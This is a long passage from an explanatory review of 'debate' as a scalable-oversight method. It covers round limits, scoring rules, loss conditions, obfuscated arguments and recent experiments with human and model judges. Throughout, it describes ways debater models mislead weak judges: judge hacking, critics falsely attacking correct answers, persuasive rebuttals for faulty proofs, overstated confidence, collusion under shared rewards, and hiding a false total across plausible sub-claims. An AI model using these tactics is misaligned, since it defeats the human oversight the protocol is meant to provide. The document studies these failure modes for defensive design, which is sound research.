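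Proposition 13 states the limit more simply as *C*/2<sup>⌊√*N*⌋</sup>, where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of the number of rounds, rounded down. This formula is too optimistic for some short debates because the last step of the published proof drops a factor of *n*. For 10 rounds, it gives 0.125 instead of 0.19.

The proposition shows a debate can get close to the truth without covering everything, provided importance falls off quickly. A designer would need some reason to believe it does, because it may not. In a computer program, for example, one wrong character in an unimportant-looking line can make the whole program fail.

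### Three ways to end a debate

Irving and colleagues proposed a fixed limit on the number of statements. A program can enforce the limit, and the judge knows in advance how much it will have to read. But the designer has to guess how many rounds the question needs. The debaters also know which turn is last, and the critic that learned to agree first and attack last relied on that.

A second option is to let the judge continue the debate until neither debater adds anything relevant. This would help against stalling, because in the debate about the boat, Bob would eventually run out of repaired defects to raise, and Alice could show that the boat had passed both tests. The judge might need a lot of patience, though. The judge should also stop only when both debaters have run out of relevant points, since otherwise Bob could end the debate about the safety tests by saying something irrelevant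 in his first turn.

The judge also needs a way to recognize relevance, and checking whether its opinion is still changing is not enough. Suppose a light depends on four switches, each equally likely to be up or down, and learning the positions of the first three leaves the judge's belief that the light is on at 1/2. A judge who stopped there would miss the fourth switch, which determines whether the light is on.

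The third option is Barnes and Christiano's rule that a debater can give up part of its reward to add a round. Neither debater can then be sure of having the last word, because the opponent can always give up some of its own reward to reply.

The size of the penalty for extra rounds matters a lot. In the example of the machine that has passed five safety tests, suppose each debater has two turns and Alice's reward is the judge's final belief in her claim. She gets 1/8 without extra rounds, and she needs three more rounds to prove the claim.

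| Extra rounds Alice buys | Judge's belief | Her reward if a round costs 0.2 | Her reward if a round costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If each extra round reduces Alice's reward by 0.2, she does best by requesting all three, and the judge learns the truth. If the deduction is 0.3, she does best by requesting none. Even with the smaller deduction, requesting one or two rounds leaves her worse off than requesting none, so a model in training might try a single extra round, lose reward and never learn to request all three.

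The designer must also decide who, if anyone, receives the points deducted from Alice. If Bob receives them, he ends with 0.6 and Alice with 0.4, although she has proved her claim. If nobody receives them, the game is no longer zero-sum, and both debaters share an interest in keeping the debate short. Nobody appears to have tested this rule with trained models.

### Early experiments with one and two turns

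The first experiments on length used people and gave discouraging results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers argued for a right or a wrong answer to questions about long stories. Each wrote one argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three passages from the story as evidence. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between the two answers.

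In a study by Parrish and colleagues, judges were most accurate when they saw the selected passages without the arguments. The arguments for the two answers did not respond to each other, and the researchers suggested that debate might work only if the debaters can reply to each other.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this later that year. New writers attacked the original arguments, and 16 experienced judges had five minutes for each decision. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with passages alone, 72.8% with arguments as well, and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments. The rest were wrong answers or abstentions. These differences were too small to be reliable, and the result was similar when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

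These judges could look at the story themselves. In the later experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, judges could not, and debate helped them much more. Elasky and colleagues suggest in their review of this work that the reason may be that debate is good at bringing out hidden evidence.

More turns did not seem to matter much. Arnesen and colleagues trained another model for single-turn debates and found that judges were about as accurate as in the two-turn debates. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three.

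Extra discussion can do harm when models try to reach agreement instead of competing before a judge. In *When Order Matters*, most of the accuracy gain in a test with 50 difficult science questions came by the fourth round. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), models discussed whether a text was relevant to a search query. After two rounds, they tended to agree that the remaining unclear texts were irrelevant, even when they were relevant.

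### What a critique adds

Three studies from 2026 compared debates of different lengths using much stronger models. In each, a proposer gives an answer, a critic responds, and some versions add a rebuttal.

| | Arcadia Alignment, July | Elasky and colleagues, May | Kenton and colleagues, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Programming, formal proofs, grid puzzles | Programming, grid puzzles | Competition-style mathematics |
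| Pressure to win | Best-of-N sampling | None beyond the instructions | Reinforcement learning |
| Critic | Must attack every answer | May agree or disagree | Earns more when the judge rejects the answer |
| Judge | Gives a one-word verdict | Writes an explanation | Reasons before deciding, except in the weak-judge runs |
| What the study measures | Accuracy of the selected answers | Accuracy of the judge's verdicts | Accuracy of the proposer's answers |

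Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the main judge. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), miniF2F-LEAN (proofs written in the Lean language so that a computer can check every step) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about patterns in coloured grids). The group chose questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right.

For each question, the group sampled 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It used these samples to work out what would happen if the players tried harder to win. A critic that tries harder picks, for example, the one critique out of ten that most lowers the judge's confidence in the answer. A proposer that tries harder picks the answer that best survives such critiques. The group then checked whether that answer was correct.

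Selecting answers with the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles but led to judge hacking on the programming problems. Adding a critique reduced judge hacking on both the programming and the Lean tasks. The proposer won less often, and its selected answers were more often correct.

A critique also adds text, so the improvement might have come from the extra computation. To check, Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer as much room to think as the longest debates took up. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

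One debate about a programming problem shows how much a single critique can change a judge's confidence. The problem asks how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point on a star with *N* arms of *M* points each. The proposer had guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) because it gave the right result for the one example in the question. One critic tested the formula on a star with two arms of one point each and wrongly calculated that its result, 6, was correct. After that critique, the judge gave the answer a 59% chance of being right. Another critic tested the same star and said the result should be 4, which reduced the judge's confidence to zero.

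The second critic was right that the formula fails, but its figure is also wrong. The first step reaches one point, and reaching the other takes four more steps on average, so the correct result is 5. A proposer with a rebuttal could have pointed out the critic's mistake and perhaps prevented a wrong answer.

In the Elasky study, a critique helped three of the five pairs of debater and judge models. In those three pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when it heard only the proposer, and rejected correct answers about as often. This fits the safety-test example, where one failed test is enough to refute a claim that takes many turns to prove.

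Kenton and colleagues measured the effect of a critic over a whole training run. The critic raised peak accuracy by two points, but they gave more weight to the finding that accuracy then stayed near its peak with a critic and fell without one as training continued. This matters because a developer training on questions with no known answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there.

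The match between the judge's verdicts and the truth steadily worsened without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. The judge was a weaker model that could solve about 67% of the problems itself. Training by debate was slower, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The two-point gain is less certain than the reported 99.87% probability suggests, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

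### What a rebuttal adds

The three studies differ more on whether the proposer should get to answer the critique. In Arcadia Alignment's study, a rebuttal made the selected answers more accurate on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI but less accurate on the Lean proofs. It also raised the proposer's win rate most on Lean, where the judge had to predict, without running the checker, whether a proof would pass. The proposer probably used the rebuttal to talk the judge into accepting faulty proofs.

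Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that rebuttals had no measurable effect. For the three pairs that benefited from debate, removing the rebuttals left the judge's verdict the same in 94% to 99% of cases. They also ran three comparisons on mathematics problems, making eight in all. Each judge received a score from 0 to 1 for how well it identified both right and wrong answers. Judges scored higher with rebuttals than without them in four of the eight comparisons and lower in the other four, with differences ranging from 0.019 in favour of rebuttals to 0.050 against.

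Extra speeches could do more harm when there was no critic. On mathematics problems, the largest Qwen pair scored 0.641 when the judge saw only the proposer's answer and 0.535 when the proposer then defended it. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found the longer defence led judges to accept more wrong answers.

In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a rebuttal helped only when the judge was weakened so that it could not reason before answering. With that judge, the rebuttal raised the proposer's accuracy close to the level reached with the standard judge and a critique alone. The weakened judge's verdicts started out less reliable than the standard judge's and still became less reliable during training, at about the same rate.

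### Whether the findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible. A rebuttal can help only if the critique has misled the judge and the proposer can correct the mistake. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' study could agree with a correct answer, which left fewer false attacks to rebut. One commenter called the set-up a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and Elasky agreed that it was not adversarial.

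The judges in that study also seem to have largely adopted the critic's opinion. The judge in the largest Qwen pair classified about 88% of the programming answers correctly when the critic was right, but only 47% when the critic was wrong. A rebuttal won't change much if the judge has already decided to trust the critic.

The critics Arcadia Alignment used, by contrast, had instructions never to concede and no private space to think before they wrote. They often listed several supposed flaws before finding a real one, so a proposer's answer to such a critique could be useful.

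The judge's ability also seems to matter. Kenton and colleagues' standard judge could solve many of the problems itself, so it relied less on a rebuttal than the weakened judge did. Arcadia Alignment's judge had to answer with a single word, which makes it more like the weakened judge. But the judge's ability can't be the whole explanation, because letting Arcadia Alignment's judge reason first on the programming problems changed little, except to make the proposer more accurate when there was no critic.

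The findings also concern different questions. Elasky and colleagues measured whether rebuttals improved individual verdicts, and they warn that the same speeches might still be useful in training. A rebuttal could change few verdicts and still affect which answers a model learns to give. Debaters could also learn new tricks from rebuttals, as the DeepMind study found.

Studies disagree more sharply about whether the critic needs to improve along with the proposer. Arcadia Alignment found that selecting the strongest critiques made no significant difference, on average, compared with using ordinary ones. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that critics that did not learn during training did no better than having no critic, and concluded that training both players together is essential.

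This may be because the proposer in Arcadia Alignment's study could only choose among answers that the model had already produced, while a proposer in training has thousands of chances to find arguments that a fixed critic can't answer. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its method could easily miss a small benefit, because the estimates get noisier as the critic becomes more selective.

In a follow-up analysis posted with the study, averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques of the same answer improved accuracy much more than choosing the harshest critique. A designer with additional computation might therefore do better to collect several independent critiques than to add another round, although this would not help with questions that the debaters need many turns to break down.

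None of the three studies tested such questions. The judge could read the whole answer from the start, and the debates had only a few speeches, so the results provide little evidence about the long debates in Propositions 9 and 10. Cost is one obstacle to testing longer debates. Arcadia Alignment's method already needed about 52,500 calls to the debater model per question, which cost around $500. One more turn with 20 samples would raise that to about a million calls and $10,000.

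## What makes a debater lose

The judge of a debate needs a rule for deciding who lost. Irving and colleagues gave the sample instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." This doesn't cover a debater who makes nine good points and one false one, or who ignores a question. In argument games, a player with no legal reply loses, but a debater writing free text can always write something. Designers have therefore tried more specific loss conditions, but debaters can abuse each of them.

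| A debater loses if | What the rule rewards | How a debater can abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent catches it in one misleading statement | Accuracy in every detail | Say very little, or hunt for trivial slips |
| It leaves an objection unanswered | Thorough replies | Raise more objections than the opponent has room to answer |
| It loses the final, narrowed claim | Having no weak step in the argument | Mislead with true claims, or overstate confidence |
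| Its answer is further from the judge's final belief | Predicting the judge's belief | Give the answer the judge will believe instead of the true one |

### Refuting one point or answering them all

In competitive debate, judges penalize a team that fails to respond to all of its opponents' arguments. Irving and colleagues chose the opposite rule, under which a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of its opponent's arguments, even if the opponent made several.

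Debates need a rule that one flaw is enough to defeat an answer, because it keeps them short. Suppose Alice's answer rests on three claims, each of those rests on three more, and so on for four levels, making 120 claims in total. Under this rule, Bob can pick the weakest claim at each level, and the debate has to examine only four. If each side had to answer everything, they would have to go through all 120.

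The rule also stops a debater from abandoning a refuted argument for a new one. In the vacation debate, Alice would have lost if she had switched from Alaska to Hawaii instead of finding a problem with Bali, because she would have admitted that Alaska was not the best answer.

Human judges may find it hard to rule against a debater over a single misleading point. Irving and colleagues imagine that Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. The judge may still want to side with Bob because of the convincing point, so the researchers think judges may need explicit instructions.

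The rule makes sense when an argument depends on every step, but many arguments combine separate pieces of weak evidence. Suppose Alice has ten independent clues that a painting is genuine, and each doubles the odds. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024. If Bob shows that one clue is worthless, Alice loses under the rule, even though the other nine still multiply the odds by 512.

Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. Alice could also summarize what the clues add up to and let Bob challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the judge can combine the clues by a simple operation such as addition, but Irving and colleagues don't know whether it works in general. It can also be harsh on small errors. If Bob shows that one clue multiplies the odds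 by 1.5 instead of 2, Alice has overstated a point, even though the total falls only from 1024 to 768.

### Losing the last claim

Under Barnes and colleagues' 2019 rules, the debate narrows in each round, and whoever wins the last claim wins the debate. A debater can exploit these rules by making only true claims that together give a false impression, since the opponent then has no false claim to pick.

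Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) revises the rules to deal with this. The debaters can now spend the next round debating which answer is better, given everything both sides said in the current one. An honest debater can use that round to explain why the opponent's true claims don't support the opponent's answer. The judge also compares two answers to a question instead of ruling a single claim true or false, because some claims are hard to classify that way, such as "the king of France is bald" when France has no king.

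Training debaters to win as often as possible would also teach them to exaggerate their confidence in uncertain claims. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater wins whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time, because 99.99% is then the closer figure.

Barnes and Christiano solve this by scoring each debater on the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the exaggerating debater gains log(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, on its opponent when the claim is true. When the claim is false, it loses about 5.3, because it gave that outcome a probability of 0.0001 and its opponent gave 0.02. On average it loses about 0.09 per claim, so training that maximizes the average score rewards honesty.

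Irving and colleagues noticed a related problem with rewarding only wins. A Go player who is behind may start a risky fight that will probably worsen the final score but might win the game. A losing debater might similarly search for a subtle argument, which would be useful, or try a bold lie. Suppose Bob will lose by 0.2 if he argues honestly, while a lie gives him a 10% chance of winning by 0.2 and a 90% chance of losing by 0.8. If only wins count, he should lie. If the judge awards scores, lying is worse for him, because he would lose by 0.7 on average instead of 0.2.

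Feature debate also uses scores, but they don't help if the judge's belief is wrong. In the example of the five safety tests, the best answer was 1/8 although the true answer was 1.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. If the judge finds compelling evidence that a debater has lied or misled, that debater should lose. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can accept it. The judge then doesn't have to weigh two long cases against each other, which can be much harder than spotting a lie.

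The assumption will often be false, because a model in training may be debating another dishonest model. Barnes and colleagues argue that this does not affect best play. The table gives an invented example with two dishonest strategies. Each figure is how often the strategy in that row beats the one in that column.

| | Honest | Lie A | Lie B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| Lie A | 45% | 50% | ? |
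| Lie B | 30% | ? | 50% |

If both debaters play by the same rules, an equilibrium strategy must win at least half the time against every opponent. Neither lie wins that often against an honest debater, so honesty is the only equilibrium, whatever the missing figures are. This holds even if the judge handles debates between two liars badly.

Those missing figures may still matter a lot in training. Early on, a model may know only dishonest strategies, so what it learns depends on how the judge decides debates between liars. Barnes and colleagues worry that a judge might reliably prefer complete honesty to lying without preferring a debater who lies less. A model would then get no reward for lying slightly less and might never find the honest strategy.

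A commenter on their write-up was more optimistic, because the debater who lies more blatantly will usually get caught first. Suppose 10% of Alice's statements and 30% of Bob's contain a lie that the other can expose. If they take turns speaking, starting with Alice, until one exposes the other, Alice wins 73% of the time, which gives Bob a reason to lie less.

The commenter added that the result depends on how judges treat irrelevant points. If Alice catches Bob in a lie, he will argue that the lie has nothing to do with the question. If the judge accepts this, Bob escapes punishment. If the judge punishes every mistake, debaters will search for harmless ones instead of discussing the question, and honest debaters will be punished too, since they also make mistakes.

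### Conceding or challenging an objection

Under the 2019 rules, a debater that challenges an objection instead of conceding it may lose the whole debate over that point. If the debaters concede every objection before the rounds run out, the judge has to decide what the concessions mean.

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume in that case that they would more likely than not have found each objection valid if the debaters had argued about it, and that there were no other obvious objections they would probably have accepted.

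They were fairly sure these assumptions were wrong. Suppose the dishonest debater, Bob, has a 10% chance of winning. He improves his odds by making any objection that gives him a better chance than that, even if the objection is probably false. His opponent, Alice, should challenge it only if challenging it gives her a better chance of winning than conceding it.

Suppose Bob makes a false objection that he has a 15% chance of persuading the judge to accept. If Alice challenges it and it becomes the subject of the next round, her chance of winning falls from 90% to 85%. If the objection does little damage to her argument, she can concede it and stay close to 90%. She should therefore concede, and the judge, following the instructions, then assumes that the false objection was probably valid.

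The judge has no simple way to correct for concessions, because their value as evidence depends on when debaters choose to concede, and that depends on what debaters expect the judge to infer. For example, if the judge learned to ignore concessions, a debater could concede valid objections without penalty.

### Demski's doubts about the judge

In 2020 Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether any instruction a person could plausibly follow would give debaters the right incentives. The instruction would have to make honesty the best strategy and reward progress towards honesty while the debaters were still bad at debating.

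Demski considered a debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. An honest debater should split the list in half, as in the prime-counting debate, and let the opponent challenge one of the two sums. Demski then looked at what different instructions would reward.

The simplest instruction for the judge is to vote for the answer that seems more likely to be true. Early in training, the judge has no reason to believe either debater's claims about the two halves, so making such claims doesn't help a debater win. Late in training, the judge may have learned that the debater who answers first is usually right, because the second has to find a different answer. The judge will then tend to dismiss the second debater's objections as lies. Even if the second debater exposes a false statement, the judge may think it was a harmless mistake.

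Another instruction is to accept any statement unless someone has refuted it and nobody has refuted that refutation. Demski quickly dismissed this because it rewards whoever speaks last.

Under a third rule, the first debater to say something recognizably false loses, and if nobody does, the judge votes for the more likely answer. Suppose Alice says the sum is 92, and Bob says it is 91, with 50 in the first half and 41 in the second. Bob has made three claims that Alice can attack, while Alice has made only one. Her best strategy is to refuse to explain her answer, so the debate never reaches numbers that the judge can add.

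Paul Christiano replied that the judge should assume the speaker of an unchallenged claim could have defended it in the remaining rounds. If Bob supports his answer and Alice neither supports hers nor challenges his, Bob should win. If no rounds remain, the judge should rely on their own best guess. Christiano accepted that this assumption would be false early in training, and that nobody yet knew how much a judge should infer from a claim that could survive a debate of a given length.

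The bias towards the first answer seems easier to fix, because the designer can hide who answered first or assign the answers in advance. But in a later essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski still thought it strange to expect a person to believe claims about enormous computations until someone disproves them. Demski preferred a judge who assesses each claim on its merits, although such a judge might be unable to settle the harder questions that debate can settle in theory.

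### Penalties for false criticism

In the propose-critique-decide study of July 2026, critics learned to attack correct solutions. The researchers then suggested a large penalty for a critic if the proposer can show that its criticism is spurious.

The penalty for being exposed would have to be large enough to deter false attacks. Suppose a critic earns 1 if the judge rejects the solution and 0 otherwise. When it attacks a correct solution, it fools the judge 50% of the time, and the proposer exposes it 20% of the time. Its expected reward from a false attack is then negative only if the penalty is more than 2.5, so a designer might choose 3.

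Suppose another critic has found a real flaw that is hard to explain. The critic has a 40% chance of convincing the judge, and there is a 15% chance that the judge will wrongly call the criticism spurious. With a penalty of 3, the critic loses 0.05 on average by speaking up, so it stays silent and the wrong solution survives. A penalty can deter false criticisms without also deterring real ones only if the judge is good at telling them apart, but the critics learned to make false attacks because the judge was bad at this.

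The proposer also needs a turn after the attack, which it did not have when the critic saved its attack for the last turn. The designer has to decide who gets the points the critic loses. If the proposer gets them, it has a reason to call every criticism spurious.

Another option is to reward critics for agreeing with correct solutions. In the discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Elasky pointed out that a critic in this format has no reason to concede unless it is rewarded for doing so. But a critic that received a reward of 0.4 for agreeing would also agree with a wrong solution whenever it had less than a 40% chance of getting the judge to reject that solution.

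David Africa said in the same discussion that AI debaters tend to be too eager to agree and have trouble arguing aggressively. Training them to be aggressive might fix this, but Africa warned that the aggression could spread to their other behaviour.

### Rewards that do not sum to zero

Rewarding debaters for agreeing can give both of them a reason to leave a wrong answer unchallenged. Irving and colleagues had already rejected shared rewards because of this risk of collusion. Kovařík argued in 2020 that even a mild departure from zero-sum rewards can discourage a debater from pointing out flaws. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes Kovařík's argument in full.

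Under one example rule, both debaters lose if the debate is inconclusive. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of winning, and Alice notices a serious flaw in Bob's answer that is hard to explain. If she points it out, there is a 10% chance that the judge gets confused. If the judge doesn't get confused, her chance of winning rises to 55%. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| What happens if the judge is confused | Alice's average score if she stays silent | Her average score if she points out the flaw |
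|---|---|---|
| Draw, worth 0 to both | 0 | 0.09 |
| Both lose | 0 | −0.01 |

Alice should point out the flaw if confusion counts as a draw, but keep quiet if confusion makes both debaters lose. The second rule would seem sensible for a discussion between colleagues because it encourages people to be clear, but here it protects Bob's wrong answer.

In an ordinary debate, a debater that has said something false has no reason to admit it, because its best chance of winning is to keep defending the claim. Demski therefore proposed a scoring system that does not sum to zero, in which the judge scores each statement as the debate goes on. A debater gains 1 point for convincingly refuting the opponent's last argument and loses 2 points when the opponent refutes its own last argument. It loses no further points by conceding.

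For example, someone finds a 100-dollar bill and asks what to do with it. Alice suggests buying a kitten. Bob objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying donuts for the office instead. Bob gains 1 point and Alice loses 2. Alice replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues avoid donuts, so she gains 1 point and Bob loses 2. Bob then concedes, because he would probably lose another 2 points if he replied with something false.

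The loss has to be larger than the gain because the debate might end before anyone exposes a lie. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and the opponent refutes every lie if it gets to reply. If a refuted debater lost only 1 point, a convincing lie would gain 1 point and lose 0.9 on average, so the liar would end up 0.1 ahead. With a loss of 2 points, the liar ends up 0.8 behind on average.

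But the larger loss also discourages honest criticism. If Bob sees a real flaw, has a 60% chance of convincing the judge and then faces a 35% chance that Alice refutes him with a lie, he loses 0.1 on average by speaking. Demski acknowledged that if debaters can always find a convincing but false refutation, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain by harming the other but both do better if neither does. Both debaters would then want to stop as early as possible. After a discussion with a commenter, Demski added a note conceding that the proposal offered little reason to prefer this scoring to a zero-sum game.

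Irving and colleagues suggested a zero-sum way to stop debaters from defending earlier lies. A new pair of debaters would take over at each step, and the judge would score each pair separately. The seventh Alice would then have no reason to defend a false statement by the second Alice. However, the judge would have to assess statements from the middle of the debate, which may be as hard as assessing single moves in Go is for a novice.

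### Letting the two models agree

A more radical option is to drop the contest and ask both models to find the right answer together. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with debate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They borrowed from human mediation, where a mediator helps two parties settle a dispute instead of deciding who wins.

Jiang and colleagues gave two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which test expert knowledge in many subjects. They kept 620 cases in which the two models in a pair disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

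In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns and could not concede. In disagreement resolution, each model looked for the crux, the specific premise or step that caused the disagreement. It then reconsidered its answer and either kept it or adopted the other model's. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns. In a third arrangement, the models did not respond to each other, and the judge read a separate explanation from each.

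| Judge's accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate explanations | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, model pair and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in 8 of them. One of the two answers was always right, and debate's average accuracy only matched what a judge would get by tossing a coin between them.

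Disagreement resolution compares less favourably with other simple methods. With GPT-4o and Claude, judges did better when they read separate explanations instead. The gap was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where they averaged about 57% with separate explanations and 38% with disagreement resolution. Always trusting the more accurate model in each pair would have given the right answer 64.6% of the time on average, but this requires knowing which model is more accurate.

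The judge, GPT-4o-mini, did very little to resolve disagreements. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result therefore depended almost entirely on which model changed its mind. GPT-4o changed its mind especially often. About 50% of its decisions were switches from the wrong answer to the right one, but 36% were switches from right to wrong. Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases where both models settle on the wrong answer.

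The models were often about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence was of little use in detecting these traps. Jiang and colleagues converted each model's stated confidence into a probability, with "high" counting as 0.75, and measured the squared error. A model that always said "high" would score about 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The actual scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.14 for right answers and from 0.41 to 0.55 for wrong ones.

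Working together had less of an advantage when the judge was better. With GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but debate led by about 3 points for the stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can learn from the conflict between two arguments, while weaker ones find it easier to check an agreement.

They did no training and assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. A developer training models this way would need to choose what to reward. If two copies of a model shared a reward whenever the judge accepted their answer, they could earn it by agreeing on almost anything.

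## Arguments in which neither side can find the flaw

Rules that narrow a debate to one claim depend on the honest debater knowing which claim to attack, and Barnes and colleagues found in 2019 that the honest debater sometimes doesn't. In one physics debate, Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was confident that without friction both jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one jet would go further. The honest side was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

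Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it contains a flaw but is so large or tangled that neither debater can locate it. A debater who makes such an argument wins if the opponent must find the flaw or lose.

### A false total with plausible parts

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a counting problem. Suppose two debaters are arguing about how many trees grow in a forest of 1,024 plots. Both know from planting records that there are 100,000. They can count the trees in one plot exactly, but they don't have time to count every plot, so they can only estimate the number in any larger area. The judge can check one plot.

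Alice, who is dishonest, claims that there are 100,008 trees in the forest, and now has to say how many are in each half. Her estimates are 49,900 for the west and 50,060 for the east, which add up to 48 fewer than she needs, so she adds 24 to each and claims 49,924 and 50,084.

If Alice had added all 48 to the west, Bob would have challenged that half. But he has the same estimates as she does, and both of her figures are 24 above them. On average, each half contains four of the eight extra trees. Bob has to guess which half to challenge, and Alice then splits that half in the same way.

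| Times Alice has split her claim | Plots still in dispute | Extra trees still in dispute, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 8 |
| 3 | 128 | 1 |
| 6 | 16 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/128 |

Each guess leaves half of the extra trees behind. If the extra trees are in eight different plots, Bob ends up at one of those plots in only one debate out of 128. In the other 127, the judge counts the trees in the last plot and finds that Alice is right about it, so she wins.

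In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always choose the half with the wrong count because he knew the true count for each. Here he knows only that the total is wrong. Defending his own total of 100,000 wouldn't help much either, because his figures for the two halves would also be estimates and probably contain mistakes.

### Why the judge can't reject every suspicious argument

In their 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano reported that they could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater starts with a related claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the claim with another chosen in the same way. After many repetitions, it is either defending a true claim or has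 made enough false claims to support almost any answer.

The judge could let a debater win for saying, "One of your steps is wrong, but I don't know which." But a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody knew when they wrote. An honest debater can show that it is not prime by running a fast test and proving that the test is reliable. A dishonest debater can choose some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof of the test's reliability must also contain a mistake somewhere.

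A judge might see through this trick, since checking a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. Judges had no such clue in the physics arguments, because honest arguments there were also long, and a mistake in any of many steps could ruin them. An expert may know the answer from experience but be unable to write a short justification that a layperson could check.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if a random search would find its flaws. Such a search would work if the argument is small, or if it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. Researchers later designed protocols around each possibility.

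### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). One debater must write out the whole argument, which prevents flaws from being hidden. The blog post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the protocol with a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to collect the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse what remains.

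1. Alice writes out every step, including what she predicts a human expert would say about each study.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Bob can find a mistake by repeating Alice's work and comparing each step. If the task takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs at most about *T* log *T* steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the task is. Irving and colleagues' original theorem allowed both debaters unlimited computing power.

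Experts may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so Alice can report probabilities instead. Holland and colleagues used this version to show that a debater could hide information.

The main assumption is that it is practical for the debaters to write out an argument in which a person could check every step. A model may recognize a badly designed study at once because it has seen so many others. Justifying that recognition to a person could take an argument as long as the model's training data.

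Expanding only the disputed step saves work, but it lets obfuscated arguments succeed again. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 to explain to a person. The full version has a million steps, but Alice would have to write only 2,000 if Bob first chose which step to explain. To choose, Bob needs to know which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong, and Alice can fill her argument with steps that neither of them can settle.

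The blog post suggests that Bob could test Alice on similar problems in which he has secretly planted the answers. If she can't solve them, she probably can't justify her own steps. This test works in some of the post's examples and fails in others.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob can win without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.

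1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest figure is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
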